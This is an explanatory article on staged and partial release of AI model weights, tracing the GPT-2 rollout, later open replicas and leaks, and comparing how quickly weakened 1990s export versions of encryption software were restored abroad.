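# Staged and partial release of AI model weights, and whether withheld versions stay ahead

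## What does it mean to release a model's weights in stages or in part?

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model's output becomes useful, and they then hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model without asking its developer.

Most developers either publish that file or keep it private. Some publish a weaker, older or reduced version of a model that anyone can obtain (the public version) and hold back a stronger or fuller one (the withheld version). In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, leaving time between them to look for harm and prepare defences. In a partial release, the developer leaves something out of what it publishes, such as an ability, a component or the largest size of the model. A single release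 can be both staged and partial.

### Open and closed models

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner, or not at all. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access. At the most closed level, no outsider can use the model. At the next three, people can use it through an app, send it requests from their own programs through an interface called an API, or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. All four of these levels count as closed. At the remaining levels, people can download the weights, sometimes with the training data and code.

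The press often calls downloadable models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

The distinction that matters for withholding is between a model that people can query and one they can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by allowing downloads. While the model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can update its safety filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer.

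Microsoft has twice tried to withdraw weights it had released. In 2024 its researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code and models. In August 2025 the company published VibeVoice, which turns text into speech. Eleven days later Microsoft (2025) removed the code, having found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Someone had uploaded a copy of the large version the day before, and a community collection on Hugging Face, *vibevoice-models*, lists that copy under Microsoft's original permissive licence. Bengio and colleagues think taking a model down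 is still a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person will find a copy. Corrected weights don't reach everyone either, because a developer cannot make anybody install them.

Unlike downloaded weights, a hosted model can be withdrawn from everyone who uses it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June the company announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison 2026), and *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the return of Fable 5 to 1 July. If people had downloaded the weights, no order could have deleted their copies, but they also would not have lost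 access for nearly three weeks over a finding that the developer disputed.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is the reason for staging a release, since any step short of publishing the weights leaves the developer free to decide later whether to go further. If the developer waits too long, it loses time, as do the people who would have put the model to good use, but it cannot undo publishing too early. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what anyone learns or repairs in the meantime, and on whether somebody else publishes an equivalent model first.

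### Four arrangements

Developers have split public from withheld versions in at least four ways, and the names for them overlap badly.

One way to stage a release is to publish a smaller model first. The developer trains several sizes of the same model, releases the smallest, and releases the larger ones later if no serious harm appears. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. Meta's practice in August 2026 looks similar. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes Glimmer, a new open series that Meta made from its larger proprietary system, Muse Spark, by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). If the larger model is never released, however, the release is partial rather than staged.

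A developer can also release the same model to a few users first and then widen access. On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, only selected security partners would work with the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks. Z.ai had already acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights once they were released.

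The same sequence can have ordinary commercial causes. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, offered its Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Within three days, demand exceeded its computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that open weights could spread K3 well beyond the company's machines. A gap of a few days between a hosted launch and the release of weights is therefore weak evidence that anyone used the time for safety work.

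The third arrangement is to publish a model with an ability or component removed. In December 2025, Microsoft released a faster, real-time VibeVoice with its voices in a fixed, embedded format. Microsoft (2025) said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and shorten the delay before the first sound, and asked anyone who needed a custom voice to contact the team. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Meta similarly wanted in the spring of 2026 to keep some pieces of its new models proprietary before it opened versions of them. Of the arrangements, this one is the most vulnerable to fine-tuning, because outsiders who hold the weights can try to train the missing ability back in.

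Finally, a developer can release the weights of an old model when a new one arrives. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a month after it launched Grok 4. Musk called the older model the company's "best model last year", Jiang reported in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. He also promised to release Grok 3 within about six months, according to Open Source For You's *Elon Musk and xAI open source Grok 2.5* (2025). This practice is a rolling delay only if the developer does it regularly, releasing each version after a set time while a newer one stays closed.

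The arrangements differ in what a developer can learn while it waits. A developer that publishes a smaller model can observe how the whole public uses it, including people with bad intentions, but must guess how far the findings apply to the larger model. If it gives a few users access to the full model, they can test the model itself, but the developer chose them because it trusted them. By the time a developer releases an old model, it may have a year or more of records from hosted use. A developer learns almost nothing about a component it removes, because nobody outside uses that component.

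### How "staged release" changed its meaning

In 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues) used "staged release" narrowly, for the publication of GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. OpenAI used findings from the smaller models in deciding what to do with the larger ones. It also let four research organisations work with the larger models before the public could, but the paper treated this separately, as "partnerships".

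The meaning of "staged release" then changed. In 2023 Solaiman, by then at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, proposed a scale of six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. "Gradual or staged access" is the second level, just above fully closed and below hosted access, so the term now described a level of access rather than a sequence of releases. A year later *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguished two kinds of release. Its "staged release of model weights" begins with API access, for trusted partners or for everyone, and ends with downloadable weights. Its "gradual or incremental" release widens access to a hosted model and need not end in a download. Bengio and colleagues now define the staged strategy as "releasing models to progressively larger groups", with no mention of model size. The broadest version comes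 from an engineer quoted in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), who would start with research papers, then offer a hosted service, and publish the weights last.

All of these practices are reasonable, but people mistake experience with one for evidence about another. OpenAI published weights at every stage of its 2019 release and could not have withdrawn any of them. A company that announces a staged release today may be giving a few hundred customers access to a service that it can shut down at any time, and may have no plan to publish weights.

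### Lag and capability gap

A withheld model's lead can be measured in time or in ability, and the two measures are easy to confuse. The lag is the time between a withheld or closed system reaching some level of ability and a public system reaching the same level. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the best withheld system and the best public system on a single date. The best withheld system often also sets the frontier, the highest level of ability that any known model has reached.

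Suppose evaluators run the same test on a withheld system and the best public system every six months, and that scores rise steadily between test dates.

| Date | Withheld score | Public score | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 points | earlier scores needed |
| 1 July, year 1 | 45 | 35 | 10 points | earlier scores needed |
| 1 January, year 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 points | 12 months |
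| 1 July, year 2 | 60 | 45 | 15 points | 12 months |
| 1 January, year 3 | 80 | 60 | 20 points | 6 months |

At the start of year 2, the public system scores 40, which the withheld system had reached twelve months earlier. At the start of year 3, the public system scores 60, which the withheld system had reached only six months earlier. Over that year the lag has halved, but the capability gap has doubled from 10 points to 20. Someone could therefore truthfully report either that public models are catching up or that they are falling behind.

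Let W(t) be the withheld system's score at time t, P(t) the public system's score, and L the lag in months. By definition, the public system's score now equals the withheld system's score L months ago, so P(t) = W(t − L). The gap is therefore W(t) − W(t − L), which is the progress the withheld system made during the lag. This equals the lag multiplied by the withheld system's average rate of improvement over that period. In the example, the lag halved but the rate quadrupled, from 10 points in twelve months to 20 points in six, so the gap doubled.

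The gap in scores can also shrink while the lag in time grows. If the withheld system stays at 80 throughout year 3 while the public one climbs to 70, the gap shrinks to 10 points. But the withheld system had passed 70 in October of year 2, so the lag has grown to fifteen months.

Both measures have weaknesses. The size of a gap depends on the test. Ten points may be trivial in one part of a scale and enormous in another, and the gap closes as both systems approach full marks, however much their abilities really differ. Uneven points don't affect lag, which depends only on when each system first passed a given level. But nobody can know the lag for the withheld system's newest ability, which is usually the one people are worried about, until a public system has matched it.

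Careful writers mix the gap in capability with the gap in time. Bengio and colleagues say the "capability gap" has narrowed, then give it as less than one year, and Zhang does much the same. Mozilla uses both units, quoting an average difference between open and closed models of eight points on one index, or about four months.

### Ahead of which public model?

A second confusion probably matters more for policy. A developer's withheld version can be compared with that developer's own public version or with the best public model from any developer. Suppose the company behind the withheld system in the example had published a reduced version that scored 50. On 1 January of year 3, its two versions are 30 points apart, but the best public model, from a rival, already scores 60. If another rival then publishes a model that scores 79, the company's two versions are still 30 points apart, but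 withholding the stronger one preserves a lead of only one point over the best public model.

Whether withholding a model still limits access depends on how it compares with other developers' models. The gap between a developer's released and withheld versions shows how much it has chosen to hold back, which may interest its customers and competitors, but someone who wants the ability will use any available model that has it. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that "motivated actors can still replicate results even if we choose not to release".

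Before releasing its later open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and that leading open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. On that skill, then, withholding the closed model's weights kept very little from the public. OpenAI still concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add some new biological capability, and one test is weak evidence that it could not.

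Anthropic made the same comparison in its own defence in June 2026, arguing that the flaws Fable 5 had found in the government's demonstration were minor and that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. "Public" is also ambiguous here, because GPT-5.5 was itself a hosted model that OpenAI could monitor or withdraw. A rival's hosted service weakens the case for withholding, but less than downloadable weights would.

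The usual term for this reasoning is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Tse and colleagues treat that risk as minimal where an open model only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere, though they concede that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available. Marginal risk also depends on who is using the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) asks release committees to weigh the substitutes available to each kind of actor, since a state laboratory and a lone beginner have different alternatives. Each release also changes the baseline for the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can greatly increase total risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

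## What did the staged release of GPT-2 achieve, and what became of later models held back?

The term "staged release" comes from the release of GPT-2, which remains the best-documented case. OpenAI published its reasoning at each step. Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, later drew on interviews with 42 AI researchers, including staff at OpenAI and students who had set out to copy the model.

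### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, using the text of eight million web pages. By adding one predicted word after another, the model could continue a short prompt for a page or more and stay mostly coherent, which earlier models could not do. It still made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water, and users often needed several tries to get a good passage. OpenAI made four sizes of the model, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights.

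On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of its four GPT-2 models, which had 124 million parameters, or 8% of the full model's size by MIT Technology Review's count. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited a fear of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", with examples including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that others could replicate the model, so it hoped only to limit how many could publish a copy at first and to give the field time for discussion.

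Staff had other motives too. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He also described the decision as partly symbolic, because he expected far more capable models within about five years and thought the field would not be ready to hold them back unless it began practising early. OpenAI was also in a hurry to frame the issue before somebody else released a similar model in the ordinary way. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model.

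In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the 355M model. (It first gave the sizes of the two smallest models as 117M and 345M, and some accounts still use those figures.) One reason it published the 355M model was that many groups could already train something about as good. OpenAI also began sharing the larger models with research partners. Cornell University studied whether machine-written disinformation fooled people, the Middlebury Institute studied uses by terrorists and extremists, the University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the models.

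When OpenAI published the 774M model in August, it reported early results. In one group of readers in Cornell's research, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and chosen which ones to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the 72% reflects the combined work of a human and a model.

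Detection software had an accuracy in the low to mid 90s per cent, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need 99.9% to 99.99%. If a website receives a million posts a day from real people, a detector that misjudges 5% of them wrongly flags 50,000, while one that misjudges 0.01% flags 100. Fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text even harder to detect.

OpenAI published the full model in November. By then, readers in Cornell's study had given its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.07 for the 355M model. On this measure, the full model was only slightly more convincing than the 774M model, which OpenAI had published in August. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. Middlebury's researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies,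 but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups had already published larger models. OpenAI still released the full model, saying it wanted to give future developers a test case of a complete staged release.

The lack of known misuse is hard to interpret. The danger may have been small from the start, in which case the delay protected nobody. Or people may have misused their downloaded copies without OpenAI finding out.

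### The replicas

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, any of which could have ended the delay early by releasing its model. Most of them kept their large models private. Hugging Face, which made a conversational AI system at the time, said it would not publish a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and released the code without the weights, so anyone with enough computing power could still train their own.

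In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model much like GPT-2 that they had built specifically to write fake news. Test readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team published the smaller versions, the training code and a set of detectors, but researchers who wanted the largest version had to email the lead author, Rowan Zellers. Zellers told Shevlane that he vetted requests by looking up the sender's name on Google, and that an academic address helped. The team published the largest Grover in September, two months before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2.

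Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, challenged the staged release in June by announcing that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had never used this type of model before and had spent around 200 hours on the project. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained how people might misuse the model, which left Leahy worried but still inclined to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 probably wasn't very harmful, but that it was important for laboratories to be able to take their time over more dangerous systems later, without pressure from others. Leahy immediately decided to keep his model private, and it turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's.

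On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published OpenGPT-2, the first downloadable model roughly equal to the full GPT-2. They had adapted Grover's code and collected their own training text by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. On most tests of how well it predicted text, the replica fell a little short of OpenAI's largest model but beat the second largest. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two students with no experience of language modelling could replicate GPT-2, a great many other people could too. They also thought that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

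The students put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing. An earlier version of their post had said $500,000, the value of all the computing the project used. Shevlane learned that they had trained ten models and that the first was the best, so most of the larger sum was wasted. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000 by letting a single run take more than a month.

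Google gave the students the computing for free, as it had given Leahy about $43,000 worth. Google was competing with NVIDIA to sell computing for large models, and Gokaslan believed it wanted to show how easily its own chips could train them. The cost might have deterred most individuals, but it did very little to deter the students because Google covered it.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and gave users more control over the style and content of its text. Cameron admitted that the spread of such models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 in November. The replicas mainly removed any reason the company might have had to wait longer. They do not seem to have hurried the release much, since in August, before OpenGPT-2 appeared, OpenAI was already planning to publish the full model "in a few months".

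### Was it worth doing?

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person could not have downloaded a model like the full GPT-2 for four to seven months. OpenGPT-2 came out after six months. Someone who thinks a plausible email would have been enough to get the largest Grover model could defend an earlier date.

Many AI researchers had objected to the plan from the first day. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard word-prediction test by 0.8 points, "so it's dangerous now". The joke was partly fair, since the methods were familiar and the improvement on that test was small. But OpenAI was worried about the model's long passages, whose quality was new. Others suspected a publicity stunt, since OpenAI was raising money in 2019 and had let journalists try the model before other scientists.

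Zellers had a more substantial complaint, that withholding GPT-2 was itself the biggest danger because researchers could not develop defences against a model they could not study. He offered his Grover detectors as proof. A researcher at another laboratory told Shevlane that this was motivated reasoning, and that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced good defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane is also doubtful, because a detector helps only if websites run it and readers care about the result, and models may eventually write text that no detector can tell from a person's.

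However, he largely agrees with the critics about access. OpenAI offered Zellers's group the use of a smaller model through a demonstration page, without the weights or control over how the model selected words. The group decided it couldn't do its research that way and built Grover instead. Gokaslan and Cohen had also wanted to study GPT-2 but had failed to get it. OpenAI's caution about outside researchers therefore helped produce the replicas that cut its delay short. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that researchers need not fear losing it if they report something unflattering.

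The best argument for the staged release is its possible effect on how other laboratories release models. In the following year Google, Microsoft and Facebook each withheld models partly because of the risks. Cameron thought OpenAI had drawn enough attention to change how the press would treat a careless release. But Cameron was an interested party, and Shevlane could not interview the people behind those companies' models. Large companies can also block a publication or worry about bad press without any new norm. Still, several laboratories waited for OpenAI even though they disagreed with it about the danger, which many critics had thought impossible.

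Clark himself later called it "a big problem" to justify present policy with imagined future risks, in a retrospective that Willison (2024) quotes. He stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the effects of AI more systematically.

### Two years for GPT-3, four months for DALL-E 2

OpenAI kept the weights of its next language model, GPT-3, private instead of releasing them in stages. It described the model in a paper in May 2020 and began offering it as a hosted service in June. Outsiders could then study the model without having a copy, which eased the conflict over research access.

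GPT-3 was also far harder to copy. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took over 100 times as much computation to train. Leahy tried again as a leading member of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective. He now favoured publishing because he thought safety researchers with little money needed such a model to study. He told Shevlane that GPT-2 had generally fitted on a single processor, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which took a team of good engineers. Google's free programme could not supply enough computing. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a model of GPT-3's size, until CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company moving into cloud computing, offered its processors in return for help in testing them. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed delivery. EleutherAI published a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and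 one with 20 billion, still nearly nine times smaller than GPT-3, in February 2022.

Models of GPT-3's full size came from better-funded groups. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, which it had built to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. In July BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers, published BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on a French public supercomputer. The cost of training had given OpenAI a lead of about two years, but the cost of training any given model keeps falling. By May 2024, training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch took 90 minutes and $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024).

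Image generators took much less time. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. That August the British company Stability AI launched a rival, Stable Diffusion. It planned to offer a hosted version first and publish the weights soon afterwards, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. The leak made little difference to the final outcome, because Stability AI had always meant to publish them, but the company lost the chance to postpone the release if the hosted version revealed a serious problem.

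People later discovered that Stable Diffusion 1.5, published in October 2022, could generate sexual images of children. Runway, the company that had published it, took it down in August 2024, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. As with Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and VibeVoice, withdrawal ended only the official distribution. By then people had had nearly two years to copy the model and had fine-tuned many others from it.

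### LLaMA and the trouble with trusted researchers

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights themselves, rather than only a hosted service, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

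OpenAI had shared the larger GPT-2 models under contract with a few partners, and gave some of them only a secure interface for generating text. Meta relied on every recipient of the weights to keep them secret, and one leak made them public. Meta's approach did provide the proper research access that critics had demanded, but a developer who gives full copies of a model to many people should expect it to become public.

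The table counts each lag from the announcement of the withheld model to the arrival of a comparable one outside its developer's control.

| Withheld model | Withheld from | First comparable model | Lag | Route | How comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Replication by students | Close, with slightly worse scores |
| GPT-3, 175B | May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | about 24 months | Rival company | Doubtful: full-size weights only on application |
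| GPT-3, 175B | May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | about 26 months | Research collaboration | Doubtful: similar size, ability less certain |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | about 4 months | Rival company, with a leak | Loosely: same task, quality varies with the request |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | LLaMA itself, March 2023 | about 1 week | Leak | Identical |

The GPT-3 figures need the most caution. Meta published the smaller OPT models openly but gave the full-size weights only to approved researchers. OPT-175B was therefore not open-weight in the usual sense, and BLOOM has the better claim to be the first open-weight model of GPT-3's size. Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in ability. Leahy's replication of GPT-2 was the same size as the original but much worse, mainly because it had too little training data, Zellers thought.

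By early 2022, OpenAI's customers were using hosted versions of GPT-3 that the company had trained further to follow instructions. BLOOM came out about 26 months after the original GPT-3, but it had to compete with these better versions and was probably still behind them.

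## How long did weakened export versions of encryption software trail the full ones?

OpenAI and Meta chose what to withhold, whereas American software companies in the 1990s were required by law to withhold their best encryption from foreigners, and many of them objected. They offered a full version at home and a weaker "export-grade" version abroad. Programmers outside the United States tried to restore several of these products to full strength. Many of their emails survive, so the delays are unusually easy to date.

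### Two versions of the same browser

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The scrambling method, called a cipher or an algorithm, is often public. If the cipher is sound, an eavesdropper can do no better than try one key after another. A key's length is measured in bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

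The US government originally controlled most encryption under the Arms Export Control Act, so companies needed a licence to export it. A product could instead fall under the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules if its keys were short enough. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives the usual threshold as 40 bits. No law limited what Americans could use at home. Netscape, maker of the best-known early web browser, therefore offered 128-bit keys to Americans and Canadians and 40-bit keys to everyone else. Anyone downloading the 128-bit version had to declare that they were eligible, according to a Netscape notice copied into a mailing-list message, *Re* (1998).

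A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tries 100 million keys a second would try them all in about three hours and find the right one in half that time on average. A 128-bit key has 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possible values. The same machine would need about 5 × 10^22 years on average, roughly four trillion times the age of the universe.

A university could nearly reach that speed at the time. *Fortify for Netscape* (McKay, 1997) reports that in early 1997 Ian Goldberg, at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. That required testing at most 87 million keys a second. About 5,000 computers working together over the internet broke a 48-bit key in 13 days. In June 1997 another group broke a 56-bit key after about four months, using idle time on tens of thousands of machines.

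Key length sets only an upper limit on security. In September 1995 Goldberg and David Wagner found that an early Netscape browser chose its keys so predictably that they could recover one within hours on a single workstation. A longer key adds little protection if an attacker can guess how the software chose it, so two versions could differ in security much less than their key lengths imply.

### Putting the encryption back

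The first of these restorations involved Kerberos, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lets people prove their identity to computers on a network. It relied on DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys that had been an American standard since the 1970s. MIT first released Kerberos to the public on 24 January 1989 (Kohl, 1989, *Kerberos release is ready*).

Two weeks before the release of Kerberos, Jerome Saltzer of MIT set out a plan for sending a copy to Bond University in Australia, which wanted one. *Kerberos export plan, issues, and action items* (Saltzer, 1989) reported that lawyers at IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation agreed that MIT could export Kerberos as ordinary software if it contained no encryption. MIT had to delete both the DES encryption routines and every call to them, meaning each line elsewhere in the program that ran those routines. If the calls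 remained, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government and advised on export licences, would treat the rest of the program as "ancillary encryption equipment". In a later message, *Re* (1989), Saltzer guessed that this was because only someone very knowledgeable could put the calls back in all the right places.

The stripped version of Kerberos, which MIT called Bones, still ran, but anyone with some skill could forge its credentials. Eric Young, the programmer at Bond who restored the encryption, explained in *Re* (1995) that MIT's staff had run a program called "parania", presumably named after the fish, over Kerberos, and that "Bones" referred to what was left.

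Young had encryption working at Bond by 29 August 1990, as he reported in *Bones at bu* (1990). He released the result as eBones two weeks later, nearly 20 months after MIT published Kerberos. That gap overstates the difficulty of the job, because Young had put the work aside and only recently resumed it. Programmers in Australia, Finland and the Netherlands had also written their own versions of DES by June 1989, so nobody had to invent a cipher. But the first eBones was unfinished. Young warned in his release note, which Oxbrow passed on in *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)* (1990), that his DES routines were not yet compatible with MIT's and that he had tested the programs on only one type of computer. Other people later made eBones fully compatible with MIT's Kerberos.

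Netscape left much more in its export browser than MIT had left in Bones. The browser contained the same ciphers as the domestic version, with no built-in limit on key length, but it kept only 40 bits of each key secret. Where a cipher needed a longer key, the browser filled the remainder with bits that an eavesdropper could see. Farrell McKay, an Australian, wrote a free program called Fortify that altered the browser in a few places so that it kept all 128 bits secret. The user ran Fortify once and then browsed as before.

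McKay's notes for version 1.1.0 are dated 14 October 1997. Export-grade Netscape had been in use since at least the summer of 1995, when Young and David Byers, and independently Damien Doligez in France, broke one of its keys. The lag was therefore roughly two years, although foreigners willing to use a different program could get strong encryption sooner. In 1995 Young and Tim Hudson published SSLeay, a free code library for SSL, the protocol Netscape used to secure web connections. By February 1996 the head of MarketNet, a British company, was advertising a browser with 128-bit SSL that was still in development (*crypto export laws*, 1996).

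Netscape tried to narrow the difference legally. Its next export browser, Communicator 4, included 128-bit encryption but switched it on only for websites with special approval. With other sites, it used at most 56-bit encryption. Outside the United States, only certified banks could apply for approval, and McKay had heard of no approvals by October 1997.

In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code (the instructions programmers write and edit) of the next Communicator, known as Mozilla. Hamerly, Paquin and Walton (1999), who were involved in the release, recall in *Freeing the Source* that the government insisted Netscape remove the encryption and "every hook that called it". Glave (1998), in *Aussies Out to Give Mozilla Crypto Punch*, gave a different reason, that Netscape's licence for RSA Data Security's algorithms did not let it publish them. Both obstacles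 may have been real.

Netscape released the code on 31 March 1998. Young, Hudson, McKay and seven others had already formed a group to put the encryption back, and by 2 April Metzger (1998), in *mozilla w/ssl... already!*, had told a cryptography mailing list that the group had added SSL. They called the result Cryptozilla. The lag was only two days, but the group had more than two months' warning and used a library that Young and Hudson had been developing for about three years. Mozilla's own project did not publish source code for SSL until 11 February 2000, after the government had relaxed the rules.

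### A program in twelve volumes

Phil Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, reached foreigners through a printed book. The US government restricted the export of encryption software but not of printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, the German mathematician Hortmann (1995) described scanning it to reconstruct version 2.6.1.

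Activists repeated the exercise on a much larger scale with PGP 5.0. The books came out in mid-June 1997 in 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code, and volunteers took them to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. More than 70 people offered to correct the scanner's errors. One of them spent about twelve hours on his hundred pages, mostly counting spaces and tabs. If he was typical, the whole job took over 700 hours. The University of Oslo's website had the code by 13 August, about two months after the books appeared, according to Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997). Someone had already put an unlicensed copy of the program on a Dutch server by July.

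Only two people, Ståle Schumacher in Norway and Teun Nijssen in the Netherlands, scanned and corrected the next version, PGP 5.5. They took about 100 hours between Christmas and 5 January 1998, according to Nijssen's reply in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998). Their scanner fed pages automatically, but Nijssen gave most of the credit to the books. The publisher, PGP Inc., had obeyed the export law while making its restriction easy to get around. The new typeface printed visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, and a companion volume described how to scan source code and supplied a program for repairing errors. Nijssen said he had received no special help and would have refused it, but he thought the company had tested the scanning itself this time.

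Each interval in the table starts with the release of the full product, except Mozilla's, which starts with the release of the stripped code.

| Product | Starting point | Restored version outside US control | Lag | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberos | January 1989 | eBones, September 1990 | nearly 20 months | Work paused; first release incomplete |
| Netscape browser | by summer 1995 | Fortify, by October 1997 | about 2 years | Other 128-bit software came sooner |
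| PGP 5.0 | June 1997 | Scanned source, August 1997 | about 2 months | Unlicensed copy by July |
| Mozilla | 31 March 1998 | Cryptozilla, by 2 April 1998 | 2 days | SSL library already about 3 years in development |

The lags shrank mainly because programmers could reuse earlier work. Young had written his DES code for eBones, and it later became part of SSLeay. RSA Data Security also built the code into a toolkit that it sold in the United States and could not freely export. Young (1998) cited this as evidence that people outside the United States could implement cryptographic algorithms.

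Australian law also mattered, because it controlled exports of encryption on disks and tapes but had no comparable control on downloads. *RSA Down Under* (McLellan, 1999) reports that in June 1998 an Australian defence official suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson under a law on weapons of mass destruction. A government minister responded by praising the country's "generous" encryption policy as an opportunity for business. McLellan was hardly neutral about the policy, being a consultant to RSA's parent company, which had just hired both men. But the account shows how much proof a company needed to get official approval. Although strong encryption could by then be produced quickly abroad, Young and Hudson spent months convincing American examiners that their new commercial library owed nothing to American code. Young discarded and rewrote any part whose foreign origin he could not document.

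### The bargain over Lotus Notes

The international edition of Lotus Notes, an email and document-sharing program, had been limited to 40-bit keys. Lotus negotiated a compromise and, for Release 4 in January 1996, devised a scheme that made Notes harder for everyone except the US government to break. Kaufman (1996) published the company's explanation in *Re*.

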